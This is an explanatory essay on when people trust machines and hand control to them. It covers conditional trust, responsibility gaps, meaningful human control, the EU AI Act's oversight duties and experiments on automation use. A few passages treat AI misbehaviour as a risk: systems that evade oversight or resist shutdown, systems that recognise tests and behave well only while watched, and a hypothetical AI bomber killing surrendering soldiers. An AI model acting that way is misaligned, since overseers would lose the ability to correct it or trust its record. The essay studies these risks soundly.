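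Ferrario and colleagues define a system as trustworthy if there are good reasons to rely on it without checking, and they count the cost of checking as one such reason. An awkward consequence is that a cheap, inaccurate program can be trustworthy for a company that can afford nothing better. They call this relative trustworthiness and compare it to the situation of a family in debt that has to leave a child with an unknown babysitter. They agree that it is a poor goal for designers and that giving people better alternatives is often more worthwhile. Even so, people who say they trust a system may mean only that they cannot check it.

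Later work treats monitoring as a matter of degree. Ferrario and Loi (2022) describe the intuition that trusting something means relying on it with little or no monitoring. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* goes further and measures trust by how efficiently a person relies on a system, given how much they monitor it and what they expect to gain. On this view, anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some extent. This makes trust easier to measure but abandons Baier's original contrast.

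### The cost of checking everything

The main argument for unquestioning trust is that checking everything would use up most of the gain from delegating, so people who want that gain have to leave some things unchecked. If answering an email takes four minutes, and checking a program's draft takes three because it means reading the whole correspondence, someone who checks every draft saves only one minute per email.

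Nguyen gives the example of a shopping list that he and his wife keep in a shared online document. Whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. If he stopped to work out whether they needed each item, he would be doing the work the list was meant to save him. Checking can also spoil the task itself, as when a climber is too busy worrying about the rope to climb well.

The argument is too strong as a claim about individual checks, because some work is much quicker to check than to do. In the earlier invoice example, having a good checker look at every payment was the cheapest arrangement.

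But even that clerk accepts many things without checking them. She assumes that the screen shows the right invoice and that she remembers the supplier's terms correctly. If she checked those against other records, she would have to accept the other records. Nguyen makes the same point about medicine. A patient who relies on a doctor also relies on the researchers whose work the doctor has read, the statisticians who supplied their methods and the engineers who made their instruments. Nobody could check all of this, and even to follow a long piece of reasoning, people have to trust their memory of the earlier steps.

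This version of the argument is persuasive, but it shows only that people must leave some questions closed, not which ones. A hospital that cannot check everything could still decide to keep checking its diagnostic software and trust its electricity meter. The argument also gives no reason to leave a question closed permanently.

### Being ready to ask again

Nguyen's account allows a pump wearer to stop checking every dose and still be ready to investigate when something seems wrong. He compares trust to an intention to eat at a particular restaurant, which people don't reconsider every time their mood changes but do reconsider if the restaurant catches fire. Trust can also survive doubt about a single claim. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may question what the friend says about who appeared in one film and still accept the rest.

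Nguyen adds that it takes more to reopen a question than to count as evidence against the system. That may sound like a licence to ignore evidence, but an invented example shows that some resistance is reasonable. Suppose that the tube of an insulin pump is blocked on one night in a hundred. On a blocked night each glucose reading has a 90% chance of being high, and on any other night it has a 10% chance. If the readings are independent, each high one multiplies the odds of a blockage by nine:

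| High readings in a row | Odds of a blockage | Chance of a blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

After one high reading, a wearer who goes back to sleep has an eleven-in-twelve chance of being right that the tube is clear. After three, the tube is usually blocked. Real readings are less informative than this, because one heavy supper can cause several high ones. Whether to act also depends on what the action involves. An 8% chance of a blockage may justify a ten-second look at the tube but not a return to injections.

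Someone who does not question the pump and someone who calculates the odds will therefore do the same thing until the evidence against the pump becomes strong. If the wearer still explains away the third reading, her trust no longer depends on how well the pump is working.

Being ready to ask for evidence again only helps if users can see signs of failure, and many failures produce none. Nguyen takes his phone calendar's silence to mean that he has nowhere to be. But the calendar will also be silent if it loses an appointment, and he may find out only when someone rings to ask where he is. Nguyen also points out that the basic workings of a search engine might change without its users knowing. Ferrario and colleagues note that developers retrain many AI systems regularly, so the same customer may get different results at different times. A user who judged such a system last year may now be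 relying on something that works differently.

The user also has to pay attention, which is harder to combine with Nguyen's account. A climber benefits from trusting a rope partly because they don't have to think about it, but a climber who never thinks about the rope may not notice it fraying. One solution is to inspect the rope on the ground and then forget about it on the wall. Another is to leave the checking to something like an alarm or an auditor. The user then has to trust the alarm or auditor, but may have fewer things to watch.

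A system can also change the standard people use to judge it. Nguyen warns that a fitness tracker's daily scores can change what its users want from exercise. A man who took up running to feel better may come to care mainly about his score. If he then asks whether the tracker is doing him any good, he is likely to look at the score, which may be rising even though he feels worse. He is still paying attention, and the evidence is available to him, but he no longer judges the tracker by how he feels.

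### Rivals or stages

Trust based on goodwill or commitment concerns people and their motives, so it is compatible with conditional trust in machines. A patient can trust a manufacturer to be honest about faults and separately judge how well its pump works.

Conditional trust often develops into unquestioning trust, as Jones and George proposed for people at work. Ilgner's climbers start with reasons to rely on the rope and end up not thinking about it. But a person can have both kinds of trust at once, because they can apply to different questions. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how fallible memory is, including her own, and still accepts without question what she remembers having for breakfast. In the same way, an engineer could trust a pump conditionally, reviewing its failure rate every month, and still accept each dose it gives her without question.

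The two kinds of trust conflict when they call for different responses to a serious warning. Someone with conditional trust investigates the warning. Someone with the unquestioning trust Nguyen describes should also investigate if the warning is strong enough, so this trust is still conditional in a weak sense. It becomes unconditional when no warning would be strong enough, or when the user has no way of receiving one. A climber who inspects her rope before each climb and then forgets about it has both kinds of trust. If she stops inspecting it and could not say what damage would make her replace it, she has only the unquestioning kind.

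## Views on which reliability is not enough

People who trust machines conditionally and people who trust them without question may both hand a task to a machine with an excellent record. Some people would still refuse because they think the decision belongs to people or fear the machine might escape its operators' control.

Loss of control and the lack of anyone to blame can each arise without the other. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it, but the resulting flood is plainly his fault. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives an example closer to the reverse. A lift with learning software leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The building's staff could presumably switch the lift off, but Matthias argues that nobody is to blame for the delay.

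### Objections that better performance cannot answer

Much of the case for keeping control human comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, list three objections to them:

- Robots of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as telling fighters from civilians.
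- It is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is.
- When a robot commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

The objection about distinctions would no longer apply to a robot that made them reliably enough, so someone who raises only that objection still accepts that the amount of human control should depend on reliability. The other two objections would apply even to a robot that never made a mistake.

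The philosopher Robert Sparrow has defended a version of the objection about life and death, arguing that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy soldiers, or even shows disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that widely accepted weapons are no different. When long-range shellfire kills a soldier, for example, no one has considered him as an individual either. If the reply is right, the objection counts against much of modern warfare and gives no special reason to keep machines from choosing targets.

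### Responsibility gaps

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility. If the machine does something the manual doesn't describe, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

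This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. The lift's software adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it learns, and the manufacturer could not have removed them. Since nobody could have predicted or prevented the half-hour wait, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone for it. He calls this a responsibility gap. Even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best possible performance, he writes, a lift may still make errors, so the question of who is responsible for them remains.

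Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines. He wants morality and law to adapt to them, and does not conclude that people should take back control of lifts. He also notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost through taxes and insurance. That may be enough when someone misses a meeting, but it is harder to accept when a machine has killed someone.

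Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, does conclude that people should not hand over control, at least in war. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow considers who else might be responsible:

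- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer.
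- The machine would have to be a fitting object of punishment, and Sparrow thinks this requires an ability to suffer.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. Using autonomous weapons would therefore be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers to show why accuracy makes no difference. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but sending one is still wrong, partly because it leaves a decision about life and death to someone who cannot answer for it.

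The most questionable part of the argument is the claim that the officer is not responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, because he accepted that risk. An officer who deploys a machine knowing that it attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 missions seems to accept a risk in the same way. Sparrow answers that a machine that chooses its own targets is more than an unpredictable shell, but he admits that the nature of the difference "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also treats the weapons of his time as similar to other long-range weapons, so the argument applies only to machines with much more autonomy.

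In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but think a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would ensure that someone had to answer for each death. The volunteer might still face punishment for something he could not have prevented, but at least he would have agreed to it.

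### Meaningful human control

Anyone who wants humans to keep control has to explain what control is. Campaigners and governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for weapons without a detailed theory of what it meant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one. They adapted the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their actions. On that account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help a stranger does not meet the first condition, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it.

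Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions for machines:

- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would be different too.
- Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

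A system can perform well without tracking, as did a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures without error, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy soldiers by a similarly coincidental feature could have a perfect record and still go on firing when there was no longer any reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore deny that such systems are under meaningful human control, "no matter how efficient they may be".

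Tracing can fail even if nobody means any harm. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent the harm.

Under this theory, a commander could in principle control a weapon by planning its use properly beforehand, without anyone having to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to do this. Designers can also achieve control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. Meaningful control does not make a system's actions right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is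 guilty because he has meaningful control over it.

Tracking is closer to a demand for reliability than tracing is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond to the relevant facts. This makes tracking a demanding kind of reliability, which covers changed circumstances as well as familiar ones. Tracing requires a person who understands the system and will answer for it, and no improvement in the machine can supply one.

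### The worth of doing a thing oneself

A different argument is that some activities are worth doing partly because one does them oneself. It applies even when nobody could come to harm. A cable car may be a more reliable way up a mountain than climbing, but that gives a climber no reason to take it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted and argued that they would have reason not to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them.

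The earlier comparison of costs can account for people who enjoy a task or find meaning in it by counting the time they spend on it as a benefit instead of a cost. Doing the task themselves would then be better than using a free program that never made a mistake, unless the harm from their own errors outweighed the value of the activity to them. Similarly, a friend who receives a letter of condolence may value the trouble the writer took more than the quality of the prose.

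If people value an activity for its own sake, they have a reason to keep control of it even if the machine never fails. Keeping their skills in practice is another reason, but it is usually about reliability, because the skills matter most if the machine fails. The argument from the worth of the activity applies only to people who value it, so it supports letting people keep control if they want it, but not requiring them to. It is also mostly limited to mistakes that harm only the person who makes them. A man who loves driving cannot expect a pedestrian to accept a higher risk for his enjoyment.

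### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and migration. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Its aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where they can, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

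- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

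Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, however accurate they are. In this respect, the law is consistent with the view that reliability is not enough. But the oversight has to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and the general rule does not require a person to approve every decision. A system that acts first and then informs someone, level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, could apparently comply if that person could still reverse what it had done.

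As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers.

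### When the human is only a nominal safeguard

Requiring a person to oversee a machine achieves little if that person can't improve the outcome. Horowitz and Scharre, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, describe an operator who is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), operators may add little because they have incomplete information and very little time, and because people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that some systems work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

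Oversight can become a formality when the overseer has too little time. Suppose one official must approve 1,200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. If a proper check takes five minutes, the official can check only 96 of them, or 8%, and must approve the rest without one. In the earlier invoice example, a checker with so little time would catch hardly any errors, so the company would pay for checks that save it almost nothing.

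Human involvement can also make the result worse. Sparrow expects that in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, a machine will have to react faster than a person can decide. The enemy can also attack the radio link to the operator. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose.

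These points are decisive against an overseer whose only job is to catch errors and who cannot catch them. They do not refute the tracing condition, since a person can also exercise control earlier, by deciding where and when to use a system. They also do not show that the machine should run alone. If people cannot oversee a system at its normal speed, its owner can remove the overseer, slow the system down, or not use it. For lethal force, many defenders of human control would choose one of the last two, even at some military disadvantage. They have their own objection to a nominal overseer, who may take the blame for decisions he could not have changed while everyone else believes that someone is checking.

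### From Frankenstein to Wiener

People who fear losing control of machines may not object to letting a machine make important decisions, but they want assurance that they could stop or correct it. Evidence could in principle provide that assurance, whereas no evidence about a machine's behaviour would satisfy someone who thinks a decision belongs to people.

The fear is much older than computers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist creates a living being, abandons it and cannot stop it from killing people he loves. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that robots will turn on their makers. He thought the fear was misplaced. In *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs. In his stories, these safeguards are the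 Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Many of the plots, however, depend on the laws having results that nobody expected.

A machine can be dangerous without the resentment that drives Frankenstein's creature to kill. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. Wiener warned that people might not understand what such a machine was doing until it was too late to prevent harm.

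Wiener argued that disaster requires a machine to pursue a purpose that differs from what people meant and to act too fast for them to intervene. He compared this to stories about magic wishes such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. Similarly, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

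Even a working stop button is only a partial safeguard, because operators may learn too late that they should have used it. Wiener compares them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who fall over because they cannot sense the position of their limbs.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers more general AI systems. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. People now worry about systems that might evade oversight or resist being shut down, as well as machines that are too fast to stop. Experts disagree about how likely this is.

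### Why a good record does not reveal a system's goal

One of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory, shows why a good record may not calm this fear. Suppose that the owner wants profit but has programmed the factory for maximum output. While customers will buy 20,000 bottles a day or more, both goals lead to the same behaviour, which is to make as many bottles as possible. The program could run for years without a fault. If demand then falls to 6,000 a day, a program that pursued profit would cut production, but this one carries on:

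unsold bottles = (daily output − daily sales) × days until someone stops the program

If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and the owner takes 180 days to notice that demand has fallen, 720,000 bottles are left over. A better program that makes 20,000 a day with the same machines leaves 2,520,000, three and a half times as many. Until demand fell, it would have looked like the better choice.

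Durán and Formanek hold that a system's track record can justify relying on it only in situations like those that produced the record. Systems with different goals can do equally well in those situations, so the record does not show what a system will pursue when conditions change. If the goal is wrong, a more capable system will usually do more harm and may also be better at avoiding correction.

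The failure may also be hard to notice, because a system in a new situation may remain just as skilled but pursue the wrong goal. An operator might soon notice if a factory started making cracked bottles, but perfect bottles would not reveal that the factory was pursuing the wrong goal.

Wiener also argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He compared machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners. The comparison is less convincing, because a slave has interests of his own and a machine may have none. The bottle factory example does not depend on it, since the factory's program does exactly what the owner told it to do.

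### Staying within bounds as a kind of reliability

One reply is that a system can be more or less reliable at staying within bounds, so people can add this to what Jacovi and colleagues call the contract. They might require that a pump never deliver more than a set amount of insulin in an hour, or that a program halt within a second of the operator's command. Engineers can then test these requirements under unusual conditions. For the bottle factory, they could simulate a collapse in demand and find the wrong goal before it did any harm. On this view, the fear is a reason to write better contracts and run harder tests, and trust can remain conditional.

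The reply works best when the bound does not depend on the system's goal. An electrician can test a fuse without knowing about the appliance it protects. In the factory, the owner could install a switch that halts production when 50,000 unsold bottles fill the warehouse. The slower program would fill it in about twelve and a half days and the faster one in less than four. Both would still have the wrong goal, but they would waste the same number of bottles, so greater skill would no longer increase the loss.

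Other bounds are harder to specify or test. Testers can't simulate a condition, such as a fall in demand, unless they think of it first, and some conditions can't be tried out at all. Wiener pointed out that fighting enough real nuclear wars to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity first, so the machine would have to learn from games whose rules might leave out something important. A capable system might also get around a bound, or recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. A fuse can do neither, so an engineer testing one does not have to consider whether it will work differently when the test is over.

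## Does judged reliability make people give up control?

Someone who promises to hand over a task once a machine is reliable enough is predicting their own behaviour. The prediction will come true only if evidence of reliability changes how much they trust the machine, and trust changes what they let it do. Researchers can test both steps by deliberately making a machine fail and watching whether people take back control. Much of the early evidence comes from experiments with a simulated dairy.

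### Faults in a simulated dairy

In 1992, Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

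Trust was slow to recover after a fault. In Lee and Moray's statistical model, each trust rating depended partly on the one before it, so a single fault could still lower trust several trials later. Jieun Lee (2020) adds in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that trust could begin to recover even while a fault continued, though not to its earlier level. Operators may have learned how the faulty pump behaved and allowed for it.

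People who trust a machine less may still keep using it. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied how trust relates to use in four experiments on a similar plant. Trust corresponded to operators' choices when he combined it with their confidence in running the plant by hand. A model with both, plus each operator's bias for or against automation, accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers. These figures are high, but they don't show how much trust alone contributed, because the model also included the biases.

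Lee and Moray expressed the pattern as a simple rule in 1994. Operators tended to choose automatic control when

trust in the machine > confidence in oneself

and manual control when the opposite was true.

Suppose an operator rates her trust in a pump at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 6, so she leaves the pump on automatic. A fault then lowers her trust to 4, and she takes over. Several good trials later, her trust has risen to 5.5 and the pump is as reliable as it was before the fault, but she is still working by hand. If she then ruins a batch and her self-confidence drops to 5, she will switch back to automatic, even though the pump has not changed.

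This is like the choice between program and clerk in the invoice example, except that the operator has only her own estimates of the machine's skill and hers. If she overrates her own skill, she will therefore refuse to hand control to a better machine, even if she judges the machine correctly.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a similar pattern in other tasks. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder changed neither their self-confidence nor their use of the automation. In a second task, detecting hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, how demanding people found the work influenced their use of automation. Difficulty seems to make people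 hand over work only if they notice it.

### How people judge competence

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on operators' trust in a plant's automation. Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and rejected what they distrusted, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

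Losing trust over a harmless fault can be reasonable, because the fault may be evidence of a harmful one to come. If a pump sometimes runs slightly fast but has not spoiled any milk, an operator who has noticed it knows something that isn't in the production figures. Whether she overreacts depends on how much trust she withdraws.

A later replication supports the view that a machine's record matters to trust. Muir and Moray found that faith came first as trust grew. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Jieun Lee's thesis, which includes a replication with 12 male students, reports that dependability was the best predictor. People who trust a machine because it has been dependable are closer to conditional trust than people who start from faith.

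In 2011, Hancock and colleagues pooled earlier studies of trust in robots. They found that a robot's performance was more strongly associated with trust than its surroundings were, and found little evidence that the characteristics of the person mattered. This supports the link from performance to trust, but is weaker evidence that trust leads to use. Patton reviewed studies that measured both trust and use and concluded that the correlation between them is not strong. This may differ from Muir and Moray's finding partly because the machines were different. Muir and Moray's operators could switch the automation on or off, whereas in many other studies people have an aid that is always present, and researchers count how often they agree with it.

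### When a machine gets better

If people give up control based on reliability, they should hand over more as a machine improves. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust, at least, rises and falls with reliability. Participants identified the dominant colour in a display, with a recommendation from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another.

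Trust fell in the first group, as expected, but also in the second. Trust rose in another group, whose aid improved from 70% to 100% reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is hard to regain after people have used an unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

One explanation for the falling trust is that people judge the aid by its whole record instead of its recent results. If reliability rises steadily from 50% to 100%, the average over all 300 trials is 75%. Someone who expected 90% and judged by that average would trust the aid less at the end than at the start, although it had stopped making mistakes. If reliability started at 70%, the average would be 85%, closer to what that person expected. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, people were responding slowly to the evidence rather than refusing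 to consider it.

Either way, the result is a problem if trust should be temporally specific, Lee and See's term for trust that follows changes in a system. If a company releases an unreliable assistant and then repairs it, early users may still do the work themselves. People who judge a system by its whole record will also be slow to notice when a good one starts to fail, which is more dangerous.

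### What a single error does

Lee and Moray's operators lost more trust after a fault than they gained after a trial without one. Yang and colleagues studied this difference using an automated aid that erred more often. Seventy-five adults looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then chose which of two images they had seen, received a suggestion from the aid, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The aid's failures again changed trust more than its successes did.

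This is often taken as a sign of bias, but a careful observer would also react more strongly to an error by a machine that is usually right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard formula for how far one result should move a belief about accuracy. For the first result it is

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (*n* + 1)

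The result is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *n* is the number of earlier results that the starting belief counts as. Suppose someone believes a machine is 90% accurate, as firmly as if she had seen nine results. A correct answer should raise her estimate by one percentage point, since (1 − 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.01. An error should lower it by nine points. The error has a larger effect because she already expected the machine to be right.

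Yang and colleagues also found changes in trust that are harder to defend. When the aid gave bad advice, participants lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong than if they ignored the advice and answered correctly. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary patients. A diagnostic program wrongly tells both that they are at low risk of colon cancer. One insists on an examination anyway, and doctors remove the growths in time. The other cannot afford an examination and develops cancer. The program made the same mistake in both cases, so both patients have the same evidence about its accuracy, even though only one was harmed.

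Good advice also raised trust more when participants had got the answer wrong by themselves. It was of no use to those who already knew the answer. In both cases, people seem to have judged the aid partly by how much it had helped or hurt them, which can differ from how often it was right.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The most influential work on errors is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 study of "algorithm aversion". Participants could base forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgment. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of this research, a few visible errors can make people rely less on an algorithm that is better than the alternative.

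A person who learns that a model is imperfect should lower her opinion of it, but she should hand the forecast to a human only if she expects the human to do better. Aversion of this kind means judging the model and the human by different standards. It also reduces accuracy. Patton notes that people working with automation often do worse than the automation would alone, because they fail to recognise when it is right.

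In 2018, the same three researchers found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People apparently wanted some control over the result but did not need much. This finding is awkward for conditional trust because people gave the algorithm most of the control once they could keep a little, even though it was no more reliable than before. A very small adjustment can't correct a large mistake, which weakens the possible reply that being able to correct obvious mistakes makes the whole arrangement safer.

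Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". People gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The effect was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did.

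The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues' effect appeared after people had seen an algorithm err, whereas people who have seen no errors may assume that computers are good with numbers. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Someone can prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's and still prefer their own to both, as Lee and Moray's rule would predict for a confident person. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) add a third explanation, that much of the tension comes from differences between tasks. They cite Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, who found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, and Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who found that patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will overlook what is unusual about them.

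That last fear isn't necessarily a prejudice, because a patient may accept that a program is accurate for most people and doubt only that she is like them. Durán and Formanek likewise thought that a track record doesn't settle whether the next case resembles those that produced it.

### One assistant, many tasks

These judgments are harder with an AI assistant, because the same program may correct grammar well and plan journeys badly. Biswas and colleagues gave 240 American adults three tasks with what looked like a single assistant. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when detecting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right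 next time. Good performance earned a bonus, so unlike people filling in a questionnaire, participants had a financial reason to delegate well.

Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated to it more, while those who were more confident in themselves delegated less. In a model that included both measures, rating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher on the 100-point scale was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, holding self-confidence constant. Ten more points of self-confidence were associated with about 14% lower odds, holding the accuracy rating constant. This fits Lee and Moray's account from three decades earlier, though here the belief about the AI had the larger effect.

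But the beliefs were often inaccurate. On average, participants changed them in the right direction by only about half as much as the formula required. Suppose someone starts the grammar task believing the AI is 70% accurate, as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. It then gets three of the next ten right. She should now believe it is 50% accurate, because she has the equivalent of ten right answers out of twenty. If she moves only half as far, she ends at 60%, when the AI's true accuracy is 30%.

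This caution may be compatible with algorithm aversion, in which people react too strongly to errors, although the two seem to conflict. The estimate of one half pools reactions to right and wrong answers, so people could overreact to some errors and still be slow to learn on average.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When people's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Some carry-over is sensible, because a company that builds a poor grammar checker may also build a poor travel planner. But it misled people in this experiment, because the assistant was worst at grammar and best at pictures.

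Muir and Moray had similarly found in the dairy that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another of its functions, but not to an independent component or to other systems. An assistant that does everything through one chat window may look like a single component to its users. Distrust may sometimes spread beyond a single component. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

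The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI's accuracy from that of the kind of work, because each level of accuracy always went with the same task. People may have kept the grammar questions partly because they felt sure of their own grammar. Even so, the experiment is the best of the recent evidence on the second step, because participants actually gave the decision away.

### High trust with the checks left in place

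Biswas and colleagues' participants could only keep a task or hand it over, but people who use AI at work can usually also use its output and check it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) included this third option. The 56 participants, mostly computer science students at a university in Milan, each watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events. After seeing an answer that they believed came from an AI, they rated their trust from 0 to 4. They then said whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully.

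When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (odds ratio 14.97, 95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). For example, multiplying the odds by 15 would raise a probability of 6% to about 49%.

That figure suggests that trust settles the matter. The raw counts give a different impression:

| Trust rating | Trials | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
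|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 175 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 3 | 153 | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| 4 | 64 | 0% | 58% | 42% |

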